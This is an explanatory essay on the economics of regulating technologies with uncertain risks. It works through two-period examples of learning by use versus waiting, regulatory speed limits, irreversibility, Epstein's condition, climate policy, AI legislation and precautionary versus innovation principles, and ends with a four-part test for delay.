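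Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's quality grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. The planner discounts the future at 4% a year, so a permanent loss has a present value of about 71 times its current size if it grows at 2.6% a year and 500 times if it grows at 3.8%.

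Some of this delay arises because the new technology begins no better than the old one, so the planner gives up little by waiting in the early years. More importantly, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the rate at which a disaster arrives does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. A disaster-free decade is therefore just as reassuring if nobody has adopted it as if everyone has. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they concede in the working paper that early adoption may increase the risk or help people learn.

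In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that we learn whether AI is harmful by using it. A planner chooses what share *x* of the economy adopts AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, it does damage from the start, but the planner may not notice. The chance that the planner notices by the end of the first period is *x*, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm, while with no adoption the planner would learn nothing.

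Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that the damage is 3 per period if AI is harmful, and that both periods count equally. Let μ (mu) be the initial chance that AI is harmful. If the planner learns nothing, adopting a share *x* now and everything later is worth (1 + *x*)(1 − 3μ), which makes full adoption right if μ is below 1/3. When a planner would move to full adoption unless it discovered harm, learning adds:

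- 2μ*x* if adoption teaches and is reversible
- 2μ*x*(1 − *x*) if adoption teaches and is permanent
- 2μ(1 − *x*) if waiting is certain to reveal the truth and adoption is permanent

Each expression multiplies the chance that AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm, the share of the economy that the planner can still protect, and the 2 units saved by protecting it. With reversible adoption, the planner can protect the whole economy, so wider use always makes discovery more likely without limiting later choices. Full adoption is worth 2 − 4μ, which is positive if μ is below 1/2. With permanent adoption, the planner can protect only the share that has not yet adopted. If everyone adopts at once, the planner is sure to discover any harm but can no longer do anything about it. Full adoption is then right only if μ is below 1/5.

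| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Adoption teaches, reversible | Adoption teaches, permanent | Waiting teaches, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last four columns show the best share of the economy to adopt AI in the first period. If adoption is permanent and the chance of harm is 25%, a planner who learns only through use should adopt somewhat less than if it were reversible, while one who can learn by waiting should adopt nothing yet. At 35%, AI would not be worth adopting if nothing could be learned, but a planner who learns only through use should still let almost half of the economy adopt it, even permanently. Such permanent adoption stops being worthwhile when the chance of harm reaches about 38%.

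With a benefit *b*, a harm *d* and a weight δ on the second period, the limit for reversible adoption is (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit in this example from 50% to 100%. Its formula for partial adoption is also wrong, so the figures here come from re-solving the model. The main conclusions do not depend on these errors. Gans (2025), the published version, likewise concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption is reversible.

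The results depend on how often full adoption exposes harm. If it exposed harm only half the time, the limit for reversible adoption would fall from 1/2 to 2/5. If it exposed harm 2% of the time, as accidents do in the two-period example, the limit would be barely above 1/3.

The realistic way to learn about a harm depends on the harm. Gans thinks that laboratory testing works when a process behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before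 deployment. These harms are mostly gradual, and governments could observe and respond to them. Learning by use works best in such cases, so Gans's argument does not extend easily to sudden catastrophes.

A small trial can combine some advantages of both approaches. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator either release an algorithm immediately or test it in a controlled trial, called a "sandbox", and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

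In the two-period example, suppose that adoption is permanent but a trial at 5% of full scale would reveal whether the technology is safe. The trial is worth 0.01 on average in the first period. In the second, the regulator gets 1 if the technology is safe, but if it is dangerous, the regulator loses 0.03 on the trial units, which it cannot withdraw. The average total is 0.495, which is better than the 0.4 from adopting everything at once and almost as good as learning by waiting. A trial this small is much less useful if the danger appears only at full scale.

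### Capping the speed of expansion

People learn about most technologies partly by using them and partly as time passes. Some facts take both to discover. If a chemical causes a rare cancer after 20 years, neither two decades of use by a handful of people nor one year of use by millions will show it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models all three kinds of learning, with the added complication that a private firm controls the technology.

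In each period, the firm chooses the technology's scale, which can never fall. The technology is either good, in which case society gains from a larger scale, or bad, in which case society loses. The information available depends on the scale and the date. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and may know more, but the regulator has no idea what else the firm might learn, or when.

The firm also gives gains more weight relative to losses than society does. Its payoff is an increasing convex function of society's. Suppose that at full scale society gains 1 from a good technology and loses 2 from a bad one, while the firm gains the same 1 but bears only a quarter of the loss. Society then wants to expand only if the chance that the technology is bad is below 1/3, while the firm wants to expand if that chance is below 2/3.

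The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or outright caps. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by society's lowest expected payoff across every way the firm might learn and every preference of this kind it might have. A policy is robust if no other policy guarantees more. Unlike under the maxmin rule for an ambiguous hazard, the regulator uses a single probability that the technology is bad, and considers the worst case only for what the firm knows and wants.

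An adaptive speed limit is provably robust. To set one, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then makes that path a cap, revises the cap as evidence comes in, and charges no tax below it.

The proof has two steps. First, no policy can guarantee society more than the regulator would achieve by controlling the technology directly, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator does not. Second, the cap always achieves at least this much. If the firm expands up to the cap, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stays below the cap, it must have found the prospects bad enough to hold back despite its taste for expansion. Society then has even more reason to hold back, so it gains from the firm's restraint.

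A tax can fail if the regulator doesn't know how the firm weighs gains and losses. In the example, a tax of 0.5 at full scale would leave the firm with a gain of 0.5 or a loss of 1, half of society's payoffs, so it would make the choices society wants. But if another firm bore almost none of the loss, the same tax would let it expand until the chance of harm was nearly 50%.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) presents an earlier model, in which learning comes only from using the technology, and describes the danger as "weak optimism". Each stage of development passes without bad news, and the firm remains just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. Society's possible losses from this have no upper bound under many taxes, but a hard cap limits them.

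The drawback of this guarantee is that a firm that privately discovers the technology is safe must still obey the cap until the regulator learns the same thing. A regulator that knew the firm's preferences could do better with a well-chosen tax, which would let the firm act on good news as well as bad.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only robust policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This property, called time-consistency, is valuable if a government cannot bind its successors. They extend the results to cases where delay gives people time to make a bad technology good, for instance through safety research, as long as doing so is no easier at a larger scale.

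The theorems rest on demanding assumptions. They assume there is only one firm, so they leave out competition. The regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Nobody can reduce the scale once it has risen, which removes the main advantage of learning by use. The firm is also never more cautious than society. This may not hold for a drug company that fears lawsuits over an uncertain product, and a cap cannot make an overly cautious firm move faster.

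Under the theorems, the strictness of the cap also depends on the regulator's own estimates. In the example with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 3, a regulator that put the chance of harm at 25% would set the first-period cap at about 75% of full scale if it could learn only by use, and at zero if waiting were certain to reveal the truth.

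## What irreversibility adds, and on which side

In the two-period example, a regulator that expects news should wait if adoption is permanent, and should adopt if it can withdraw the technology later. Irreversibility can therefore determine the right decision, but the word has three meanings. An irreparable harm is damage that nobody can repair, such as a death. A binding commitment is a decision that its maker cannot withdraw, such as a permanent licence. A loss of later choices occurs when one step removes other options, as when a country closes its old factories and the skills needed to run them disappear. Binding commitments and lost choices create a value of waiting, while irreparable harm only increases the possible loss.

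### Three meanings in the two-period example

Suppose engineers could completely repair the damage from an accident for 40 units. The regulator would tolerate an accident chance of up to 2.5%, because 0.025 × 40 = 1. If nobody can repair the damage and the loss is the full 80 units, the limit falls to 1.25%. It falls equally for the established version and the new one, so irreparability does not produce a novelty premium. It also gives no reason to delay, because the established version is worth 0.2 per period even if its accidents kill people, and waiting loses that 0.2. A regulator that counts deaths in full and then adds a margin because death is permanent counts the permanence twice.

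Commitment is a matter of degree. Suppose the truth about the new version will come out during the first period whether or not anyone uses it, and withdrawing the technology then loses *c* units. Adopting now is worth 0.7 − 0.5*c*, because the regulator has to withdraw it half the time. (If the loss from withdrawal is above 0.6, the regulator would do better to keep even a dangerous version.) Waiting is worth 0.5, so the regulator should wait if withdrawal loses more than 0.4. An accident does 80 units of harm in all these cases, so the right choice depends only on how much is lost by changing course.

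A regulator can also lose choices by adopting a new technology even when it could withdraw that technology without loss. Suppose society already uses the established version, and switching to the new one would permanently destroy the old plants. Switching now yields 0.2 in the first period. In the second, the regulator gets 1 if the new version is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, for an expected total of 0.7. Keeping the old plants for one more period also yields 0.2 at first, but if the new version proves dangerous, the regulator can stay with the old one and get 0.2 instead of 0. The expected total is then 0.8, so waiting is better by 0.1.

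An accident may also remove choices, and the regulator should then count their loss as part of the harm. The harm from a catastrophe that killed everyone would include both the deaths and the loss of everything people would have gone on to do. If an estimate covers only the immediate deaths, it is too low and the regulator should correct it.

### Which irreversible changes matter

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes the principle that regulators facing an irreversible harm, and lacking information about its size or likelihood, should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The option might be a modest cut in emissions that keeps a larger cut affordable.

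Every act is irreversible in some sense, so a permanent change calls for special precautions only if it is large and for the worse. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays oil drilling by five years, nobody can have the oil on the original date. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but nobody proposes a special principle to prevent it.

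Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of irreversibility. In the first, irreversibility makes a serious harm more serious. An American court uses this meaning when it considers whether to halt a project before trial and asks whether the harm would be irreparable, though irreparability is not enough to win the order. In the economists' meaning, a step is irreversible if it uses up resources that nobody can recover, along with the chance to decide later with better information. Sunstein thinks only the economic meaning supports a distinct principle, with an "irreversibility premium" that depends on the details.

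Some losses fit neither meaning of irreversibility well. When people call the extinction of tigers irreversible, Sunstein thinks they often mean that tigers are unique and that money is the wrong measure of their value. He does not think this leads to any particular policy. But it makes the loss hard to count in full, and a regulator that leaves it out will set too loose a limit, whether the hazard is old or new.

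The economic meaning suggests a test of whether someone could later learn something that would make them want to undo the step. A gambler who spends a dollar cannot get it back, but no likely discovery would make the dollar important. A country that destroys its only seed bank might badly want it back if a crop disease appeared. The test also applies to precautions. Sunstein notes that cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks, and that the money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either.

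### Epstein's condition

The irreversibility effect is the result that the prospect of learning favours keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher, and Henry, proved it for decisions that are all-or-nothing or whose benefits rise in proportion to scale. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a condition that also covers partial steps with more complicated benefits. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, set out the condition in a two-period model. In slightly adapted notation, *x*₁ is the scale of the activity in the first period, *x*₂ is its scale in the second, and θ is the unknown fact. After some news arrives, the decision maker gives the possible facts the probabilities ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, written together as ξ (xi). The best second-period result they can then expect is

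J(*x*₁, ξ) = max [ξ₁B₂(*x*₁, *x*₂, θ₁) + ξ₂B₂(*x*₁, *x*₂, θ₂) + …]

where the maximum covers every *x*₂ that *x*₁ has left open. The slope ∂J/∂*x*₁ is the effect on the second period of a slightly larger scale in the first. If J is concave and smooth in *x*₁, Epstein's theorem states:

- If ∂J/∂*x*₁ is concave in ξ, better information makes the best *x*₁ smaller or leaves it unchanged.
- If ∂J/∂*x*₁ is convex in ξ, better information makes the best *x*₁ larger or leaves it unchanged.

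A concave curve bends downwards, so its average height at two points is never more than its height midway between them. Better information moves beliefs further in both directions without changing their average. If the slope is concave in those beliefs, better information therefore lowers its average and makes a large first step less attractive.

In the two-period example, ξ can be a single number, the chance that the new version is dangerous. Each unit of scale is then worth 1 − 1.6ξ in the second period. If that is positive, the regulator will expand to full scale regardless of its first step, so the first step makes no difference. If it is negative and adoption is permanent, the regulator must keep what it has already adopted. The slope is therefore the smaller of 0 and 1 − 1.6ξ, which is concave in ξ.

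Without news, ξ stays at 0.5 and the slope is 0. With full information, ξ becomes 0 or 1 and the slope becomes 0 or −0.6, an average of −0.3. The prospect of learning therefore lowers the value of adopting early by 0.3, the quasi-option value derived earlier. This is more than the first-period benefit of 0.2, so the regulator waits.

The effect can fail if a decision maker can undo the first step at a cost. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, showed that with a fixed cost for each unit restored, the slope is neither concave nor convex, and better information can make the best first step larger or smaller. Suppose the new version is 80% likely to be the dangerous kind, but an urgent need makes it worth 0.18 on average in the first period. Withdrawing it afterwards would cost 0.2. A regulator that expects no news should refuse, because its best plan after adopting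 would be to withdraw the version, for a total of −0.02. If the regulator will learn the truth whether or not it adopts, adopting now is worth 0.18 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.22, while waiting is worth 0.2. Here the prospect of learning favours adoption, because the regulator avoids the cost of withdrawal if the news is good.

The prospect of learning more can also favour a larger first step if people need equipment in place to take advantage of good news. Narain and colleagues discuss a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily do the work of machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. If they cannot, the firm buys more, because it could not otherwise expand if the price turned out to be high.

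Narain and colleagues nevertheless think the irreversibility effect holds widely. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold even when the condition fails. They consider the true exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. Their later version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), still finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time. Mäler's result helps explain the disagreement. When the slope is neither concave nor convex, some kinds of news make a larger first step best and others a smaller one, so a regulator has to consider the particular news it expects.

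### Irreversible steps on both sides of climate policy

In climate policy, irreversibility can favour either stricter or looser limits, so finding one irreversible step is not enough to choose between them. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, which favours emitting less while scientists learn how much damage they do. But a power company that builds equipment to control emissions cannot recover its money if the damage turns out to be small, which favours building less. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between these two effects.

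Suppose control equipment costs 3 units and lasts two periods. Emissions are equally likely to be harmless or to do 4 units of damage in each period they continue. After the first period, scientists will learn whether they are harmful. Building now costs 3. Waiting leads to an average of 2 units of damage from first-period emissions and a 50% chance of paying 3 for equipment later, for an average total of 3.5.

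| Can people undo first-period emissions? | Can the company resell unneeded equipment? | Cost of building now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3 | 3.5 | Build |
| Yes, for 2 units | No | 3 | 2.5 | Wait |
| Yes, for 2 units | Yes, at half price | 2.25 | 2.5 | Build |

The chance that emissions are harmful is the same in every row, and the decision changes only with the cost of undoing a mistake on each side.

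Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot be used to determine whether a government should cut emissions more because it expects to learn. They had to derive another sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. Today's emissions constrain later governments less than they first seem to, because a government that learns warming is worse than expected can cut its own emissions further. It has lost an option only if it wants less greenhouse gas in the air than would remain if it stopped emitting altogether. The damage from past emissions is still irreparable and should count as harm.

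Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, likewise conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for higher or lower emissions today. Whether either one favours higher or lower emissions depends on the costs and benefits at each date.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to choose one experiment over another. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* considers sceptics who think that warming may have natural causes. In principle, they could learn more by either raising or cutting emissions and watching the temperature. The paper favours a cut because an increase is irreversible. A regulator that can learn about a technology only by allowing its use has a similar reason to prefer the trial that is easiest to end.

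### Prudence and risk aversion

The regulator in the two-period example cares only about average results. When the stakes are large enough to make a whole society richer or poorer, its attitude to risk also affects what it should do before it learns. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good that people consume now but that may do damage later, while science gradually reveals how much. They found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. If *u* is the utility of consumption and primes mark its successive derivatives, then

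absolute risk aversion A = −*u*″/*u*′, absolute prudence P = −*u*‴/*u*″, and the condition is P > 2A

Risk aversion is a dislike of variable consumption. Prudence is the tendency to set more aside when the future becomes more variable.

Learning lets later generations make better decisions, so they are richer on average and it is less important to leave them more. But it also makes their consumption vary with what they learn, and prudent people respond to that by leaving them more.

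A simplified calculation shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the news leads later people to take a small risk, such as using more of the good when it looks safe, and this raises their consumption by *m* on average. If they choose the best amount of risk for them, the risk has a variance of *m*/A. The higher average lowers the value of an extra unit of consumption by a proportion A*m*, while the variance raises it by ½PA × (*m*/A), or ½P*m*. Learning therefore makes it more valuable to leave something for the future if ½P is greater than A, which means P is greater than 2A.

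For the utility functions that economists use most, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion (A multiplied by consumption) is below 1. Suppose two generations count equally and would split a resource in half without new information. If new information lets the later generation make better decisions and get 44% more from each unit, the present one should use 41% of the resource at a relative risk aversion of 0.5, 50% at 1 and 55% at 2. Economists usually assume values of 1 or more, so expecting better science can be a reason to take less precaution now. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

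This result matters mainly for society-wide risks, where people most often appeal to precaution, and little for a single drug or machine, which hardly changes anyone's total consumption. It concerns only the effect of expecting to learn, so it is no reason to ignore the expected damage. A binding commitment may still be a strong enough reason for caution to reverse the result.

### Regulation as the irreversible step

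The case for waiting applies to laws as well as technologies. In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses it to argue against passing AI bills. A regulator that holds its authority in reserve can still act later, so a new law has to be worth more than the flexibility it uses up. Rinehart adds that American officials already have powers to protect consumers and recall products, and he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, also cites the option value of information in defending holding off on regulation.

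This argument has the same structure as Arrow and Fisher's, but with the law as the irreversible step instead of the development. It therefore needs evidence that laws are hard to undo, and Rinehart offers none. He also treats the absence of a law as a pause, although companies keep building and selling in the meantime. If their products become difficult to withdraw, going without a law also reduces the options available later.

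Gibson and Tang (2025) use option theory to reach a different conclusion in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the possible harm is close to existential, but should write rules that they can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics also wants any future AI rules to expire automatically and be reviewed regularly. If legislators can write such rules, passing one reduces flexibility less than Rinehart assumes.

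Flexible rules also have drawbacks. Rinehart notes that regulatory uncertainty is costly for companies, so they often want clear rules. A company may not invest in complying with a rule that could lapse next year. A rule that expires before the information arrives also gives little protection, unless legislators vote to renew it.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose a middle course in which governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term but build the capacity to regulate it competently later. They argue that if governments wait to build this capacity until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Like the firm that had to buy machines before it knew the price, a regulator has to hire inspectors before it knows how serious the risks are, or it will be unable to act if they prove serious.

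### Which commitment is harder to undo

To compare the commitments in the two-period example, suppose that the government will learn during the first period whether the new version is safe, whether it restricts the technology or allows it. A government that initially restricts the technology has a chance *r* of lifting the restriction if the technology proves safe, and one that initially allows it has a chance *w* of withdrawing it if it proves dangerous. If the attempt to reverse the decision fails, the decision is permanent.

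Restricting first is worth 0.5*r*, and allowing first is worth 0.4 + 0.3*w*. The table shows how likely the government must be to lift a mistaken restriction for restricting first to be the better choice.

| Chance of withdrawing a dangerous technology | Chance of lifting a restriction needed, two-period technology | Chance needed, ten-period technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 44% |
| 25% | 95% | 59% |
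| 50% | Restricting is never better | 74% |
| 75% | Restricting is never better | 89% |
| 100% | Restricting is never better | Restricting is never better |

These figures favour allowing the technology, because it is worth 0.2 per period on average. If an accident did 100 units of harm, a dangerous version would lose as much as a safe one gains, and the average would be zero. Restricting would then be better whenever the government is more likely to undo a mistaken restriction than a mistaken approval (*r* > *w*). If an accident did 200 units of harm, the government should restrict the technology even if it could never lift the restriction. Reversibility matters most when the expected benefits and harms are nearly equal.

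Restrictions can also be irreversible in all three senses. A patient who dies because a drug was delayed suffers irreparable harm, which should be counted against waiting. A statute that legislators cannot repeal is a binding commitment. If engineers leave a field during a long ban and nobody trains replacements, the country loses the option to develop the technology later, even if it lifts the ban.

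Past cases can give rough values for *r* and *w*. The Delaney Clause of 1958 suggests that American statutes can be slow to change. Congress exempted pesticide residues from it only in 1996, long after chemists had learned to detect traces that posed very little risk. On the other side, the 16 drug withdrawals that Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite show that an agency can remove a product from the market, though Avandia shows that it may hesitate.

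However, simple counts of repeals and withdrawals can mislead, since a law may last because it works and a product may stay on sale because it is safe. To estimate *r*, a researcher would collect restrictions that later evidence showed to be mistaken, then count how many of them governments lifted and how long that took. To estimate *w*, the researcher would do the same for approved technologies that proved more dangerous than expected. The comparison should separate rules that expire by default from those that must be repealed, and products that a single company controls from those that users can copy. It should also record what each side had spent by the time the evidence arrived, because companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it as firmly as customers defend a product they rely on.

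## Whether the arguments would condemn every new technology

A common objection to all three reasons for a novelty premium is that they apply to every new technology. The risks are always ambiguous at first, researchers could always study them for longer, and anything that millions of people adopt changes the world permanently. By that logic, a regulator should have stopped vaccines, electricity and the internet.

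Smallpox vaccination shows how serious the objection is. When the English doctor Edward Jenner described it in 1798, nobody knew how it worked, how long the protection would last or what other diseases the vaccine material might carry. Ten more years of study would have answered some of these questions, and nobody can reverse a vaccination. But by a common estimate smallpox was killing about 400,000 Europeans a year, so waiting ten years could have led to millions of deaths.

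The objection is that the three reasons count against refusing a technology as well as against adopting it, and that they apply to old hazards as well as new ones. Both claims are correct, and each limits where a premium makes sense.

### When refusal is ambiguous too

The two-period example assumes that going without the technology is worth exactly 0. Suppose instead that going without it causes either 0 or 2 units of harm per period, and the regulator doesn't know which, perhaps because the technology is the only defence against a disease that may spread. Adopting the technology prevents this harm. In the worst case, adoption is still worth −0.6 per period, but refusal is now worth −2, so a maxmin regulator switches from refusal to adoption.

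The maxmin regulator would adopt even if the averages favoured refusal. Suppose the new version is 90% likely to be the dangerous kind, and there is only a 10% chance that going without it does any harm. The expected value per period is then −0.44 for adoption and −0.2 for refusal, so a regulator using expected value refuses. A maxmin regulator compares only the worst cases, −0.6 for adoption and −2 for refusal, and adopts. The maxmin rule looked extremely cautious, but it becomes reckless once the comparison includes the possibility that refusal does harm.

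Ambiguity about refusal does not abolish the novelty premium, though. It loosens the maxmin limit for established and new technologies alike:

| Harm of going without, per period | Limit for an established technology | Limit on the mean for a new technology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 0.625% |
| Known to be 1 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Either 0 or 2 | 3.75% | 1.875% |

The new technology's limit is half the established one's in every row, because its highest possible chance of an accident is still twice its mean chance. But the new version, with a mean of 1%, now passes.

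Refusing a new technology also does harm only if nothing else already meets the same need. A regulator can therefore be stricter with the second vaccine for a disease than with the first, even if their risks are equally ambiguous, because people can still get the first.

The case for waiting weakens in the same way. Suppose adoption is permanent, and the harm of going without the technology is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Adopting now is worth 0.4 in total. Waiting brings an average harm of 1 in the first period. Even if the regulator learned both the accident chance and the harm, it could expect only 0.35 in the second period, for a total of −0.65.

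Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a broader objection to a strong principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein argues that this principle gives no guidance, because it forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. For example, if a navy stops exercises that might harm whales, it may be less prepared for war. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and just over a hundred lives a year. The strong principle requires the stricter limit but also counts against it, since spending that much can itself damage people's health.

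Sunstein's objection defeats rules that forbid any option that might do serious harm, because such rules may forbid every option. It does not apply to rules that rank the options, such as maxmin or the smooth model, because these always select one. Their weakness is that the option they select depends on which disasters the regulator has listed. Sunstein thinks people often list the disasters on only one side of the decision, because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry more about unfamiliar risks than about larger familiar ones.

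### Novelty as a proxy

The calculations in the two-period example do not use the technology's age. They would favour the same delay for an old technology with an accident chance of either 0% or 2%, if the regulator could learn which before making a further permanent commitment.

Some old practices fit this description. Surgeons have long given patients antibiotics to prevent infection. Nobody knows precisely how much this contributes to the spread of resistant bacteria. More research would help, but nobody can recall a resistant strain once it has spread. Burning coal is an even older practice, and its effect on the climate is uncertain and very hard to reverse. A regulator that was cautious only about new technologies would miss both risks.

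Novelty is still a useful clue. A new technology has a short record, so the range of plausible accident rates is usually wider. Society has also not yet committed to it, so there is still something to gain by waiting, whereas people may already depend on an old technology and suffer if they lose it. A regulator can see at once that a product is new, but needs an assessment to find out how ambiguous its risks are. Novelty is therefore a sensible reason to carry out an assessment, but a poor reason to set a stricter limit afterwards, when the regulator knows more about the properties it was a clue to.

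### Narrower versions of precaution

Defenders of precaution have replied to the objection by restricting when their principles apply. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed following the worst-case rule only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out:

- Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
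- The decision makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that the rule rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes considered are realistic.

Gardiner's rule would not have stopped smallpox vaccination, because refusing the vaccine did not guarantee an acceptable outcome. The rule also requires that the outcomes considered be realistic, so a regulator cannot block a technology just by imagining a disaster. According to the philosopher Hopster, everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree on that requirement.

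Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution sacrifices little and the alternative may be catastrophic, many decision rules recommend the precaution, so such cases give no reason to prefer the worst-case rule when the trade-offs are harder. This is a fair criticism of Gardiner's rule as a general theory, but less so of its use as a filter, because a regulator that finds all four conditions satisfied can act without first settling which decision rule is right.

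A worst-case rule also need not favour old technologies over new ones. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes one ground for such rules, ambiguity aversion, from another, a general policy of giving worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. Only ambiguity aversion leads to a novelty premium.

Steel's own proposal addresses ambiguity on both sides. A precautionary rule states how bad a harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution should follow. Steel then requires the precaution to be proportionate, which involves two tests. The first, "consistency", is that the rule justifying a precaution must not also count against it. The second, "efficiency", is that the regulator should choose the cheapest precaution that passes the first test.

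A rule might forbid any option that could leave society more than 0.5 units worse off per period. If going without the technology could do 2 units of harm, this rule forbids both adoption and refusal, so it fails the consistency test. The regulator can then require more evidence of harm, such as experimental results, before an option is forbidden. If experiments point to an accident risk but the harm of going without is only a guess, the rule with this requirement forbids only adoption and passes the test. If the evidence is equally good for both harms, no such rule can justify a ban, and the regulator has to decide some other way.

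Steel also examined supposed examples of excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators had imposed no restriction in many of these cases, and in most of the others the restriction was mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This is some evidence that precautionary policies have not stopped technology in general. However, a review of past regulations can easily miss products that companies abandoned because they expected regulators to reject them.

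Governments have written similar restrictions into policy. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires regulators to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Precautionary measures must be provisional, and regulators must review them as scientific knowledge develops. Research must continue in the meantime. In food and plant safety, governments should not use tight budgets to excuse long delays.

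This matches the case for waiting, in which the premium ends when the information arrives. But the Commission ties the end of a measure to scientific progress rather than a date, and lets it continue as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high. A regulator following the Commission's guidelines could therefore wait indefinitely, whereas in the ten-period example a regulator that had learned nothing after six periods should have given up waiting and adopted the technology.

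The Commission also says that when data are missing, measures should be comparable to those in equivalent areas where the data are complete. Read literally, this comes close to the consistency default. It allows a regulator to act before the evidence is complete, but not to be stricter merely because evidence is missing.

Industry groups in Europe have promoted a rival "innovation principle" since 2013, which asks lawmakers to assess fully how a rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the two principles conflict only in their strong forms, which treat either safety or innovation as too important to trade for anything else. In their weak forms, both ask the regulator to count the cost of two errors, blocking a harmless technology and allowing a harmful one. The regulator should block the technology if the evidence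 is more than *k* times as likely to appear with a harmful technology as with a harmless one, where

*k* = (chance it is harmless × loss from wrongly blocking it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × loss from wrongly allowing it)

In the original two-period example, *k* is (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6), or 1.67. Evidence of that strength raises the chance that the new version is dangerous from 50% to 62.5%, which is the break-even point found earlier.

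Kaivanto gives a technology a red light if *k* is so low that almost any test result would exceed it, and a green light if *k* is so high that almost no result could. In between, the light is amber, which means waiting and monitoring, because the test result could change the decision. The amber range narrows as the test becomes less informative. If the test is worthless, the regulator should block the technology when *k* is below 1 and allow it when *k* is above 1, as in an ordinary expected-value calculation. Kaivanto's scheme therefore reconciles precaution with innovation partly by leaving out any penalty for ambiguity itself.

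Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes to keep the possible losses within the amber range. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes could suit particular uses of general-purpose AI models, but not the models themselves.

### A four-part test

The results so far suggest four questions for a regulator that is considering a delay:

1. Do the realistic probabilities of harm include some that would justify adoption and some that would justify refusal?
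2. Will delay bring evidence that can tell them apart?
3. Would adoption be hard to withdraw after the evidence arrived?
4. Is the cost of waiting modest, including any harm from going without the technology?

The case for waiting to learn holds only if the answer to all four questions is yes. The fourth is whether the loss from waiting is less than the chance of learning multiplied by the loss that learning would prevent.

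Ambiguity aversion is not on the list because it justifies only a modest premium for most products, and it can favour adoption when the consequences of refusal are also ambiguous. It could still change a close decision about a risk of worldwide catastrophe.

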